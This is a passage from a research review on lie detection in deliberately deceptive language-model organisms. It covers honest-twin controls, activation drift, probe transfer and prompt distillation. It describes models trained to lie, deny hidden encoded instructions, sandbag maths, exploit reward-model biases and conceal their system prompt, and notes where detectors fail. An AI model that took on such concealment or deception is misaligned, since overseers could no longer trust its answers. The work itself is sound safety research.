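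These shifts are also not percentage points. The base models already gave deceptive answers to 40% to 70% of the questions, which left little room for an increase. The harmful training raised the raw rate of deceptive answers by about 21 points on average. For Gemma 4 31B, which started at 70%, a shift of 0.425 corresponded to a rise of only about 12 points.

The benchmark also does not establish that the added false answers were lies. AI judges compared each reply with a reference fact, and on deception they agreed only moderately with a human annotator (Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Damage to a model's knowledge could also produce false answers. Models with harmful training lost an average of 1.36 points on capability tests, while their controls gained 0.14, so the side effects were not quite equal.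 Domingues and colleagues consider this gap too small to explain the result, because changes in deception correlated only weakly with changes in capability (−0.16).

Ministral 3 14B had an overall shift of 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was the only control dataset that did not use the same prompts as its harmful counterpart; less than 5% of its prompts also appeared in the insecure-code dataset. Domingues and colleagues suggest that part of Ministral's shift with insecure code may come from training on code in general. However, the other seven models had the same mismatch and did not shift as much. Ministral was also the most susceptible model across all the harmful datasets, so the mismatch may matter only for susceptible models.

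Chance is another possible explanation, because the team trained each model only once on each dataset. According to the main text, each control shared its partner's random seed, but the appendix lists the seed as one of the differences. Chance variation hardly affects the averages over 104 pairs, but it makes a single result like Ministral's difficult to interpret. Repeating Ministral's control with several seeds would help.

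### A twin for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no target answers in which to replace lies with truths, so the honest twin trains in the same environment for the same number of steps, with a reward that does not favour deceit. In Jayabahu's game, researchers could swap the two rewards for answering a rival, so that the truth earns 1.5 points and a falsehood loses 2.

Unequal updates can be a worse problem here. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives a rival three true answers and one false one. Under the deceptive reward, the scores are −2, −2, −2 and 1.5, with an average of −1.125. The lie is 2.625 above the average, so the model learns to lie more. Under the honest reward, a model that tells the truth all four times scores 1.5 each time, so no answer is above average and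 the reward produces no update.

Training the twin to adopt a harmless habit would avoid this. If the base model lies to rivals in 10% of its answers, the twin could be rewarded for a habit that also appears in about 10% of them, such as adding the word "certainly", as long as the reward doesn't favour falsehoods. Both models would then have a similar amount to learn.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* trained customer-service agents in two directions, which makes the honest direction a kind of twin. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to decide whether to give customers what a policy entitled them to. The team tried three sources of reward:

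- the final outcome of a recorded dialogue, favouring either the company or the customer
- a label from GPT-5.1 stating whether the agent had lied in a recorded dialogue
- the final outcome of new dialogues, with online training by GRPO

For recorded dialogues, the team either fine-tuned the model on the best-scoring examples or used DPO. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often the agent lied when it had a business incentive, with 95% intervals.

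| Reward and method | Reward favours the company or lying | Reward favours the customer or honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, supervised fine-tuning | +1 (−8 to +9) | **−11 (−18 to −3)** |
| Outcome, DPO | 0 (−8 to +8) | −5 (−14 to +2) |
| Lie label, supervised fine-tuning | +5 (−4 to +13) | −2 (−11 to +6) |
| Lie label, DPO | +8 (−1 to +15) | −1 (−10 to +7) |
| Online GRPO | +2 (−6 to +10) | −2 (−10 to +6) |

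Only the change in bold is clearly different from zero. In that row, the customer-trained model became more honest while the company-trained model stayed near the baseline, so the 12-point difference between them is not evidence that the company's reward taught the model to lie.

The match in that row was also poor. The base model reached the company's preferred outcome in 10% of its dialogues and the customer's in 49%, so the honest direction had many more good examples. One training set gave about 350 updates and the other about 960. The honest direction probably had the larger set, and if so, its greater change was partly due to more training.

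For online GRPO, the two directions differ by four points. The baseline cancels out of this difference, so if the two models' errors are independent and of similar size, its interval is about as wide as those in the table, or roughly −4 to +12. That range is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one. The training lasted only 50 steps, and the team warns against taking the result as evidence that other training could not increase lying. A graded comparison needs a model that reward training has made lie more, and this run cannot yet provide one because the deceptive reward produced no clear increase in lying.

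The honest direction was most informative about how well the lies worked. A lie usually counted as successful if the simulated customer did not detect it and failed to get what the policy promised. In dialogues without a business incentive, supervised fine-tuning with the lie labels raised the success rate from 41% to 77% when the reward favoured lying and to 76% when it favoured honesty. The team therefore attributes the increase to training on these dialogues, whichever behaviour the reward favoured. Without the honest direction, the first increase would have looked like a model learning to deceive more skilfully. The intervals for both increases are wide, running from about 11 to more than 60 percentage points.

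### Honest training for a model that already lies

A matched honest model is trained from the same base model as the deceptive one, to show which effects come from the training itself rather than from the lies. Honesty training for a model that has already been trained to deceive is a separate experiment that tests whether the model can be made to tell the truth.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried this on five kinds of dishonest Claude model, three of which had learned their dishonesty through fine-tuning. Their best training method taught the models to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception, and raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Because almost any further training might break a "brittle" tendency to lie, they also trained the models on code, general instructions or web text. These had clearly smaller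 effects, so general forgetting does not account for the whole improvement.

The interpretation of the improvement depends on what the model lies about. If the Eiffel Tower model says "Paris" after honesty training that never mentioned landmarks, it must have kept that knowledge in some form. But if a model lies about its own hidden behaviour, the training may remove the behaviour itself, which would make a confession false.

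This has happened with Llama 3.3 70B organisms that follow hidden, encoded instructions and deny doing so. At first they followed the instructions on 81% of the relevant prompts and confessed on fewer than 1%. After training on honest corrections of factual mistakes, they confessed on 59% but followed the instructions on only 8%, so most of the confessions were false. They also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Training on 500 ordinary instruction examples, none of them about honesty, also reduced the rate of following hidden instructions to about 8%.

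Other trained behaviours fade similarly. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), further training on harmless, unrelated data moved models' misalignment back towards the base model's level, while their scores on a science test recovered. A behaviour installed with an additional earlier stage of training lasted longer, although this result comes from a single run.

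A behaviour that seems to be gone may also just be harder to trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common treatments for emergent misalignment can leave it in place for prompts that resemble the original training data. Even without such treatment, a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when prompts were adjusted to evoke coding (65% of the time, up from 20%). A retrained Eiffel Tower model might likewise say "Paris" in conversation but "London" in the quiz format where it learned to lie.

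Researchers who use honesty training should therefore report whether the original behaviour survives, and count a confession as true only if the model still does what it confesses to. Testing with prompts in the original training format can reveal behaviour that is merely hidden. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) adds a test that retrains the suppressed model, either on the data that first caused the behaviour or on unrelated reasoning problems. An honest twin would be a useful comparison when retraining on the original data. If, for example, the liar starts lying again after 50 examples and the twin only after 500, some of the original training has probably survived.

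## Activation drift, training dose and adapter choice

A probe trained to distinguish a lie-trained model from its honest counterpart can score well by detecting activation drift instead of lying. Drift usually grows with the amount of training, so it is hard to compare a model fine-tuned on thousands of lies with one given a single line of instruction.

### Telling models apart and telling lies apart

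Zolfaghari's experiment with honest and dishonest adapters shows the difference between these two tasks. It used five base models from the Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. For each one, Zolfaghari trained an honest adapter on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and a dishonest adapter on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then averaged the activations over each text and trained a probe at every layer to identify which of the two adapted models had produced them.

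On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the first layer. It reached the same score by layer 2 on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and by layer 3 on Gemma-2-9B. On Pythia-1.4B, it peaked at 0.9997, but only at layer 23. On exam questions from another benchmark, MMLU, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for the four larger models and 0.9125 for Pythia.

A perfect score this early is suspicious, because the model has done very little processing of the question by the first few layers. The adapter alone could produce this score. Suppose an adapter adds 3 to one activation whatever the model reads, and this activation otherwise varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that compares the original model with the fine-tuned one would get an AUROC of about 0.98 from that activation alone. But a lie detector has to work within one model. Within the fine-tuned model, lies and honest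 answers all contain the extra 3, so the same activation gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The two models in the experiment probably also read different text. As a baseline, Zolfaghari ran the same procedure on the original models without adapters, and the best layers scored between about 0.72 and 0.84. If an unmodified model had read the same text under both labels, its activations would have been identical and the probe could not have beaten chance. The text must therefore have differed between the labels, presumably with correct answers under one and wrong answers under the other. Length does not explain the baseline, since a probe given only answer length scored 0.49 to 0.52.

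Researchers can separate the effects of weights and text by having each model read both answers.

| Comparison | Do the weights differ? | Does the text differ? | What a high AUROC could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model reads "Paris", lying model reads "London" | Yes | Yes | The probe detects the adapter, the text or a lie |
| Both models read "London" | Yes | No | The probe detects some effect of the different training |
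| Lying model reads "Paris" and "London" | No | Yes | The probe detects true and false text, or honest answers and lies |

Only the last comparison resembles lie detection, and it still needs the earlier controls for wording and belief.

### The trace of a training run

Zolfaghari's study revealed drift by comparing two control models trained on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe distinguished the two controls almost perfectly from the first layer onwards on all five base models. In an early version of this test, near-identical activations appeared in both the training and test data, which can inflate the probe's score. The result held after Zolfaghari kept such duplicates on the same side of the split.

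Zolfaghari considers the honesty signal largely separate from this trace, because the direction between the two controls had an average absolute cosine of only 0.016 to 0.048 with the direction between the honest and dishonest models. Llama's average was 0.038, about three times what two random directions would give in 4,096 dimensions. Removing the control direction increased the honesty probe's log-loss, an error measure that penalises misplaced confidence, by 4% to 23%.

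The low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. The control direction reflects the difference between two particular runs, and another pair would give a different direction, which could easily be almost perpendicular to the first in a space with thousands of dimensions. The direction between the honest and dishonest models could therefore reflect only incidental differences between their own two runs and still have a low cosine with the control direction.

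A better test would be to train several pairs of honest and dishonest models with different random seeds, fit a probe on one pair and apply it to another. If the probe still works, it is probably detecting a change that training on false answers reliably causes rather than a trace of one training run. Zolfaghari trained three such pairs on Gemma-2-2B but reports the probe results for each pair separately.

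The direction's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari reworded the questions by replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure or translating them into another language and back. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the training questions are phrased. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the MMLU result, since a direction tied to the phrasing of TruthfulQA questions should not work on biology and maths exams.

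The direction may instead have failed on the paraphrased questions because the adapters had changed. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, and the adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. If the direction was a trace of one pair of adapters and the activations came from another, it would fail however the questions were worded. Testing the original questions on the adapters used in the paraphrase test would show whether the rewording was responsible. Adding the direction to the models' activations to change their answers did not help to settle what it represents, because the effects were small and the text often broke down into repetition.

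Traces of training also contain information about the data. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters on a small Qwen model, two for each of 18 datasets. Rane then trained a classifier on one model per dataset, using summary statistics of its activations on 200 neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine." The classifier identified the dataset behind the other model every time, where chance was 5.6%. Accuracy was still 98.1% when Rane added a third model for each dataset, trained in most cases on largely new examples, so the trace reflects the kind of data more than the particular examples.

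True and false answers to landmark questions are two datasets in this sense. A probe might identify the Eiffel Tower model even when that model is describing its morning routine and not lying. An easy check is to apply the probe to neutral prompts that both models answer honestly. If the probe still separates the two models, it can do so without detecting a lie.

Researchers can sometimes tell what a model was fine-tuned on from the change in its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) measured how the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models differed from those of the original models on the first five tokens of random web text. Adding this difference to a fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text made its output resemble its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began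 a recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The team suspects that the trace comes from overfitting to whatever the training examples have in common. Removing the trace made the models worse on their training data but better on unrelated data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though this sometimes weakened the intended behaviour. Researchers could use the same mixture for the lying model and its honest counterpart, then check that the lying model still lies.

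### Frozen and retrained probes

To detect lies in the fine-tuned model, researchers can use a frozen probe fitted on the original model, or retrain the probe on labelled examples from the fine-tuned model. If the frozen probe fails, fine-tuning may have rotated the internal signal of lying rather than removed it.

How much a frozen probe's AUROC falls depends on how far the lie direction rotates. Suppose the probe's scores for lies and honest answers form two bell curves of equal width, the width is the same in every direction, and the AUROC is 0.95 on the original model. If the lie direction rotates by an angle θ, the distance between the curves is multiplied by cos θ. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of that distance and lowers the AUROC only to about 0.92. The drop to 0.60 in the earlier Eiffel Tower example would require a rotation of about 81°.

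*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured rotations of 17° to 35°, though for harmful requests and not for lies. The study compared each of four base models with two successors, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The AUROC of frozen probes changed little, by between −0.011 and +0.027 on prompts of the kind used to fit them and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set.

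Tsatsos also measured 38 directions for properties unrelated to safety. In the models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, these rotated about as much as the direction for harmful requests. A study of lying could use the same control, for instance by measuring the direction that separates questions from statements. If the lie direction rotates no further than unrelated directions, its rotation is probably a general effect of training.

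Frozen probes have degraded more under other training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through GRPO training on coding tasks. A frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the drop, but the paper cautions that the difference between the two probes does not separate rotation from information loss. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes decayed almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps.

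The result can also depend on which tokens the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models represent the authorship of a text. Probes fitted to the original version of each model worked nearly as well on the final version when they read the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes fitted separately to each version did worse after further training in four of six model families. Fine-tuning may therefore degrade a lie probe that reads the end of the prompt more than one that reads the reply.

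A uniform shift in the scores can make a frozen probe's cutoff useless without affecting its ranking. In the toy example from the first section, a cutoff of 0.3 caught every lie. If drift lowers every score by 0.7, the AUROC is unchanged, but even the highest-scoring lie falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so the probe catches none and its balanced accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.50. Researchers should report both AUROC and balanced accuracy, or reset the cutoff on honest answers from the fine-tuned model.

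Retraining the probe corrects for rotation and shifts, but the new probe may learn a different distinction. If the fine-tuned model lies about landmarks and tells the truth about chemistry, a retrained probe can do well by separating the two subjects.

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The original direction still separates lies from honest answers, or both probes detect the same confound |
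| Fails | Works | The direction has rotated, or the retrained probe has learned a new distinction |
| Fails | Fails | The signal has gone, the false answers are not lies, or a linear probe cannot read the signal |
| Works | Fails | The new training set is too small or badly labelled |

The second row is the hardest to interpret, but two further tests can help. The first fits the probe on lies the fine-tuned model is ordered to tell about subjects on which its training left it honest, then applies the probe to the model's trained lies about landmarks. All the examples come from the same weights, so drift cannot explain differences between them, and the probe's training data includes none of the trained lies. The test requires a model that still lies when ordered to, and the ordered lies still need the prompt-side controls.

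The other test corrects the drift without labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between the activations of two versions of a model on the same inputs. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift, so formulas based on an angle can understate the drift.

In a study of lying, researchers could fit the map on neutral text so that it cannot learn the difference between lies and honest answers. If the frozen probe then works again, drift probably caused its failure. If it still fails but a retrained probe succeeds, a new distinction becomes more likely, although the map may also be inaccurate for text unlike the neutral sample.

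Retraining a probe on the trained model's activations sometimes makes no difference. In a study of preference learning, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the trained models' replies through the original model and scored them with a probe on its activations. They then repeated the analysis with a probe fitted to the trained models' own activations. For Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the rate of undetected deception changed by no more than the variation between three seeds. However, the study included only deception that a reader could detect from the conversation, so the original model had access to the same evidence as the trained one. This would not be true of a lie about a hidden goal.

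### Reading the transcript with the base model

Running the base model on a fine-tuned model's transcripts shows whether a detector depends on the new weights or could work from the text alone. Al Zami and colleagues did this with their knowledge direction on Llama's Gender Secret fine-tune. The direction had an AUROC of 0.861 in the fine-tuned model and 0.629 in the base model on the same transcripts. The fine-tuned result was only slightly above the upper edge of the random band, 0.824.

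For these two figures, the team built the direction separately in each model. In a robustness check, they applied the base model's direction unchanged to the fine-tuned model's activations, where it scored 0.865, compared with 0.629 in the base model. This comparison is cleaner because the direction and the text were the same in both models, so only the adapter can account for the gap. The check also suggests that rotation was not a problem here.

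The same procedure gave less useful results on other fine-tunes. The Soft Trigger models in the table answer falsely when the prompt contains an informal greeting or a morning timestamp.

| Fine-tune | Fine-tuned model reads | Upper edge of random band | Base model reads | Upper edge of random band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Gender Secret | 0.440 | 0.765 | 0.497 | 0.784 |
| Llama, greeting trigger | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.911 |
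| Llama, time trigger | 0.940 | 0.870 | 0.937 | 0.918 |
| Gemma, greeting trigger | 0.290 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 0.858 |

The only attempt to replicate the Llama result, with Mistral's Gender Secret, failed. Llama's Soft Trigger models had high scores, but the base model, used as a control, scored almost as high because the trigger is visible in the text. The Soft Trigger transcripts therefore can't be used to test whether these models have an internal sign of lying.

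Even the positive result on Gender Secret has another possible explanation, because the lies and honest denials were about different topics. Fine-tuning on questions about gender could make the model respond more strongly to that topic, and a detector could pick up that response even if it had nothing to do with lying. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model cannot rule this out, because the base model has not had this training.

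To test whether training on the topic explains the result, researchers could train an honest twin on the same gender questions with truthful answers and have it read the same transcripts. If the twin also scored about 0.86, training on the topic would probably be the explanation. If it scored near 0.63, the result would have more to do with learning to lie. The result also calls for caution because a version of the direction built without the benchmark's prompt template scored 0.747, inside the random band.

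### Matching the dose

Even with these controls, a comparison can depend on how strongly researchers applied each method. Training can vary in the number of examples, the number of epochs (passes through the examples), the learning rate and the adapter size, while prompts can vary in length and force. There is no common unit for comparing 500 training examples with a 20-word instruction, so researchers have to match the methods by their effects.

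One option is to compare versions that lie equally often. Another is to match them on KL divergence, since a prompt and a training run both change a model's output probabilities. In this invented example, the model is instructed to lie about landmarks, the KL divergence is measured on requests for recipes, and the AUROC counts only false answers that pass a belief test.

| Version | Lie rate | KL divergence | Probe's AUROC |
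|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered to lie | 90% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Trained on 100 examples | 45% | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Trained on 400 examples | 90% | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Trained on 1,600 examples | 99% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Trained on 6,400 examples | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A study that used only the last version would report a gap of 0.35 between ordered and trained lies. The gap is 0.07 at equal lie rates and 0.02 at equal KL divergence. Most of the apparent difference comes from continuing to train the model long after it had learned to lie.

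Matching models on lie rate alone or KL divergence alone is not enough. The lie rate hardly changes between 1,600 and 6,400 training examples, so it is a poor measure of drift once a model almost always lies. Matching on KL divergence in this example pairs a model that lies 90% of the time with one that lies 45% of the time. As with the honest twin, the divergence should be measured on unrelated prompts, because on the landmark questions it adds little information beyond the lie rate.

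Researchers should save several checkpoints during training and report results for all of them. They can also vary the instruction to lie, from a hint to a detailed order. If the gap between methods remains at every matched lie rate, overtraining is an unlikely explanation. If the gap appears only at the heaviest training dose, the finding applies to heavy training, not to trained lies in general.

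Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled the dose of reinforcement learning by setting a target KL divergence of 0.15. During training, a controller adjusted the penalty for moving away from a reference model, because a fixed penalty would have let models of different sizes move by different amounts. The divergence stayed close to the target.

However, the reference model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, some of which were deceptive. In one run on Llama-3.1-8B, an AI judge rated 30% of the original model's replies as deceptive, 47% of the reference model's and 74% of the final model's. More than a third of the increase therefore came before the stage that the KL target covered. In a graded comparison, researchers should measure every version against the same original model.

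Following a published training recipe does not guarantee a particular lie rate. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested 12 rank-32 Soft Trigger adapters. They required at least 90% accuracy without the trigger, at most 60% with it, and enough usable reports of the model's confidence. Only six adapters qualified. They fixed these criteria before looking at the confidence results, so they could not choose the adapters that suited their argument.

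A difference in training dose can also be mistaken for a difference between models. In Zolfaghari's study, Pythia had the slowest rise in AUROC and the poorest transfer to MMLU. It was the smallest model, but it was also trained with half of Llama's learning rate and a batch size of four instead of one. If each batch produced one update, Pythia received 450 updates and Llama 1,600. The results cannot show whether size, architecture or weaker training was responsible.

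### Rank, precision and seeds

Recipes vary widely even among studies that use the same type of adapter. In this table, scale is the multiplier on the adapter's contribution, usually written as α divided by the rank.

| Study and model | Rank | Scale | Learning rate | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfaghari, Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 2 | 0.000005 | 600 examples, three epochs |
| Zolfaghari, Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 2 | 0.00001 | 800 examples, two epochs |
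| Asad and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 64 | 0.25 | 0.00005 | Nearly 22,000 examples, one epoch |
| Rane, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 16 | 2 | 0.0002 | 1.5 million tokens, one epoch |

A higher-rank adapter is not necessarily a stronger intervention. The adapter with the highest rank in the table has the smallest scale, and the learning rates differ by a factor of 40. To isolate the effect of rank, researchers should keep the scale fixed, as Rane did when testing ranks 8, 16 and 64.

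In that test, rank affected measurements of the weights more than it affected the models' outputs. A classifier trained on the weights of rank-16 adapters assigned all five rank-64 adapters to the medical domain, although only one belonged there. A classifier that used the generated text gave each dataset the same label at all three ranks. The test covered only five datasets, but it suggests that researchers who compare weights could mistake a difference in rank for a difference in training content.

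Developers often update all of a model's weights instead of training an adapter, so results from adapters may not apply to their models. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-256 adapter trains about 2.1 million weights, an eighth of the total. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this rank to approximate full fine-tuning. They cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes low-rank changes, but acknowledge that the two methods may reach different solutions even when an adapter could represent the same change. Neither they nor Rane ran full fine-tuning for comparison.

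A direct test would train a liar and an honest twin with and without adapters, choose checkpoints where the two liars lie equally often, and check whether the difference between liar and twin is the same under both methods. Until that is done, it is safest to apply findings from adapter-trained models only to models trained that way.

Numerical precision has been less of a problem so far. To save memory, Hollinsworth and colleagues stored the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate of undetected deception was the same, within error bars, at both precisions, and the detector's performance was also unaffected. These checks cover behaviour and detection but not the size of the change in activations. Running the ordered and trained conditions at the same precision takes little effort and rules out precision as an explanation for any difference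 between them.

Random seeds need more attention because each one produces a different training run. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model three times to prefer misaligned answers, found the three versions "nearly identical" and reported results for one. That is reassuring, but without figures for each run, readers cannot tell how large a difference between two models could arise by chance. In Zolfaghari's study, the adapter control results are the same to four decimal places for all three Gemma-2-2B seeds, so they probably come from one control run and cannot be used to estimate variation between runs.

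A few seeds may still leave a wide margin of error. Suppose researchers train three pairs of liars and honest twins, and the liar's average lie score exceeds the twin's by 0.15, 0.02 and 0.22. The mean difference is 0.13, with a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.38. Asking each model thousands more questions would measure the differences in these three pairs more precisely, but it wouldn't show how large the difference would be in a fourth pair.

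## Whether training only stores an instruction

Fine-tuning a model to lie may only store an instruction in its weights, so that the model acts as if it were following a hidden system prompt to lie about landmarks. The trained condition would then repeat the prompted one. A lie detector might give the prompted and trained Eiffel Tower lies the same scores even after every control for drift and dose, which would suggest that one process produces both. But if training only stored the instruction, the match would be no evidence about lies that a model learns in some other way.

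The worry applies most to model organisms made by prompt distillation, because that method deliberately copies the behaviour of a prompted model.

### How a prompt becomes weights

Prompt distillation of an Eiffel Tower liar would take five steps:

1. Write a system prompt that describes the behaviour, such as "Put landmarks in the wrong city, and deny it if anyone asks."
2. Write questions, including some to which the model should respond normally.
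3. Give the base model the prompt and the questions, and record its answers.
4. Delete the prompt from the transcripts.
5. Fine-tune the base model on what remains, so that it learns to give the same answers without the prompt.

Anthropic researchers introduced the idea in 2021 as context distillation. They used it to make a model behave as though a long prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless were still in its context.

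Cooney and colleagues used about 2,000 synthetic questions for each organism, mixed with ordinary trivia. They had GPT-5.5 lightly edit the prompted answers to make them more consistent. In the system prompts, they told the model never to mention the prompt, even in its reasoning, and to treat the contents as knowledge acquired in training.

The loss in the last step shows what the method aims for. Let p be the prompted model's distribution over answers to a question, and q the distribution of the model in training, which does not see the prompt. Averaged over answers sampled from p,

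loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the prompted model's answers, measures how much they vary, and training cannot change it. If the prompted model says "London" 90% of the time and the untrained model says it 1% of the time, the loss is about 4.15. Of this, 0.33 is entropy and 3.82 is KL divergence, which training can remove. A perfect student would answer exactly as the prompted model does, apart from the effect of the edits. Because the training is designed to make the answers similar, their similarity is only weak evidence of how the student produces them.

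### Three accounts of the trained lie

On the stored-instruction account, the weights now do the work of the prompt. They put the model into roughly the state that the order would have caused, and it then lies as a prompted model would. On the reflex account, "London" follows from the wording of the question, with no order and no suppressed "Paris". On the third account, training has given the model a lasting goal or belief, such as an aim to sell London tours, and the lie follows from that. (A new belief that the tower really is in London would make the answer sincere, so the belief tests have to rule it out.)

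The accounts make different predictions, few of which researchers have tested on trained lies.

| Prediction about | Stored instruction | Reflex | New goal or belief | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the prompted model's answers | High, even on unfamiliar questions | High only on questions like those in training | High only where the prompt and the goal call for the same answer | Not directly |
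| An added instruction to be honest | Works about as well as it does against a written order to lie | Has little effect unless it disturbs the cue | Depends on whether honesty conflicts with the goal | Only in related work on inoculation |
| Cases outside the training data | Lies wherever the wording of the instruction applies | Few lies | Lies wherever they serve the goal, whatever the wording | Partly |
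| Activations | Shift in the direction in which the prompt shifts them | Have little in common with prompted lies | Resemble lies told from the same motive | Partly |

Adding an honesty instruction would be an easy way to test whether the fine-tuned model has only stored an instruction to lie. Suppose a model prompted to lie about landmarks does so 90% of the time, but only 20% of the time if its prompt also contains "Answer every question truthfully." If the fine-tuned model has stored the instruction to lie, the same sentence should reduce its lie rate to around 20%. If it has learned to lie as a reflex, it should still lie about 90% of the time, unless adding any prompt disturbs the cue that triggers the reflex. Testing a neutral sentence of the same length would control for that.

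Cooney and colleagues' held-out tasks are the main evidence on cases outside the training data. They count against a narrow reflex, but they do not distinguish a stored instruction from a belief. The deleted Gender Secret prompt instructed the model to think about the user's gender whenever it was relevant and to tailor the answer. Choosing a feminine adjective in a French translation follows that instruction. The maths sandbagger's prompt covered all but the simplest maths questions in English, so it also covered the disguised puzzles in the held-out set.

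A more demanding test uses a case that the instruction doesn't cover. Cooney and colleagues point to an organism that Anthropic built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its hidden goal is to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It also exploited biases that its developers had held out of its training. This is better evidence of a goal, although a stored instruction to please reward models in general would produce the same behavior.

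### Traces of the deleted prompt

Some organisms write out parts of the prompt that their developers deleted. In the FIBS study, Hollinsworth and colleagues published a transcript from the organism that invents citations when answering questions about AI safety. When a user asks whether anyone has caught it giving fake references, the organism attributes a rule to "the context" in its reasoning, although the published transcript contains no such text. It then reproduces 31 consecutive words of the original system prompt. The organism that flatters Anthropic researchers also quotes its rule almost word for word.

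Cooney and colleagues write that the editing step avoids strict memorisation of the system prompt, but a 31-word match is hard to reconcile with that claim. The quotations fit the stored-instruction account and suggest how it could work in a reasoning model. The model would write the instruction into its chain of thought and then follow it, so its trained lies would be prompted lies, with the prompt supplied by the model itself.

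The recitation may also have no effect on the model's answer, since a model trained on written reasoning can learn to produce that reasoning automatically. Researchers could test this by replacing the recited rule with "I should answer this openly" and letting the model continue. If it then confesses, the recited text does affect the answer. Researchers could also remove every reference to a prompt or a rule from the transcripts before training, and check whether the model still lies.

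### What the prompted versions separate

Cooney and colleagues' test of prompted Gender Secret models is the closest existing comparison between a distilled lie and its source. The test keeps the hidden behaviour the same and changes only whether that behaviour comes from a prompt or from the weights. Each cell gives balanced accuracy, then AUROC.

| Detector | Varied prompted lies | Prompted Gender Secret | All trained organisms |
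|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.50 / 0.68 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.51 / 0.65–0.70 | 0.50 / 0.62 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.90–0.93 | 0.65 / 0.75 |

(The first and last columns of figures are medians.)

The first two detectors fail even on the prompted version, so they have trouble with lies in which a model denies something it knows about its user, whether or not training produced those lies. Only the drop in the "did you lie?" probe's performance suggests an effect of fine-tuning.

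The size of that drop is uncertain. The 0.85 comes from one hidden behaviour on one base model, while the 0.65 is a median over 13 organisms with several behaviours. For the trained gender organisms alone, Hollinsworth and colleagues read an AUROC of about 0.83 off Cooney and colleagues' chart, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for the prompted versions. If that reading is accurate, there is a real drop of 0.07 to 0.10, but it is much smaller than the 0.20 difference between 0.85 and 0.65.

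Drift does not obviously explain it. The team trained a separate "did you lie?" probe for each organism, using lies that the organism told on instruction about which country a famous city is in. They then tested whether the probe recognised the same organism's trained denials. This is close to the test proposed earlier for telling a rotated direction from a newly learned one, with instructed and trained lies coming from the same weights. As expected, the test only works on organisms that lie on instruction, and the team had to leave out one that did not do so consistently enough to supply training data.

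If the weights reproduced the effect of the prompt exactly, the probe should have worked equally well on both versions. The result is therefore evidence against an exact copy, but weaker evidence against an imperfect one. The prompted model also has an advantage unrelated to how it lies. Its context contains the sentence stating the user's gender and the order to deny knowing it, and the model can attend to that text when it processes the probe's follow-up question. The distilled model has to recover the same information from its weights.

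Adding the original prompt back to the distilled model's input would help separate these explanations. If the AUROC returned to about 0.92, the missing prompt would account for the drop. If it stayed near 0.83, fine-tuning would have changed something that the prompt can't restore.

Cooney and colleagues caution that their organisms probably still somewhat resemble prompted models, and that lies that arise at other stages of training could look different inside the model and be easier or harder to detect. In a graded comparison, a distilled organism therefore belongs next to the prompted condition and cannot substitute for a model trained directly on false answers or rewarded for deceiving a rival.

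### Better probes on the same organisms

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better detection on most of Cooney and colleagues' organisms. Their main probe, an axial probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. They trained it on 163,016 transcripts, with a new copy for each organism's activations.

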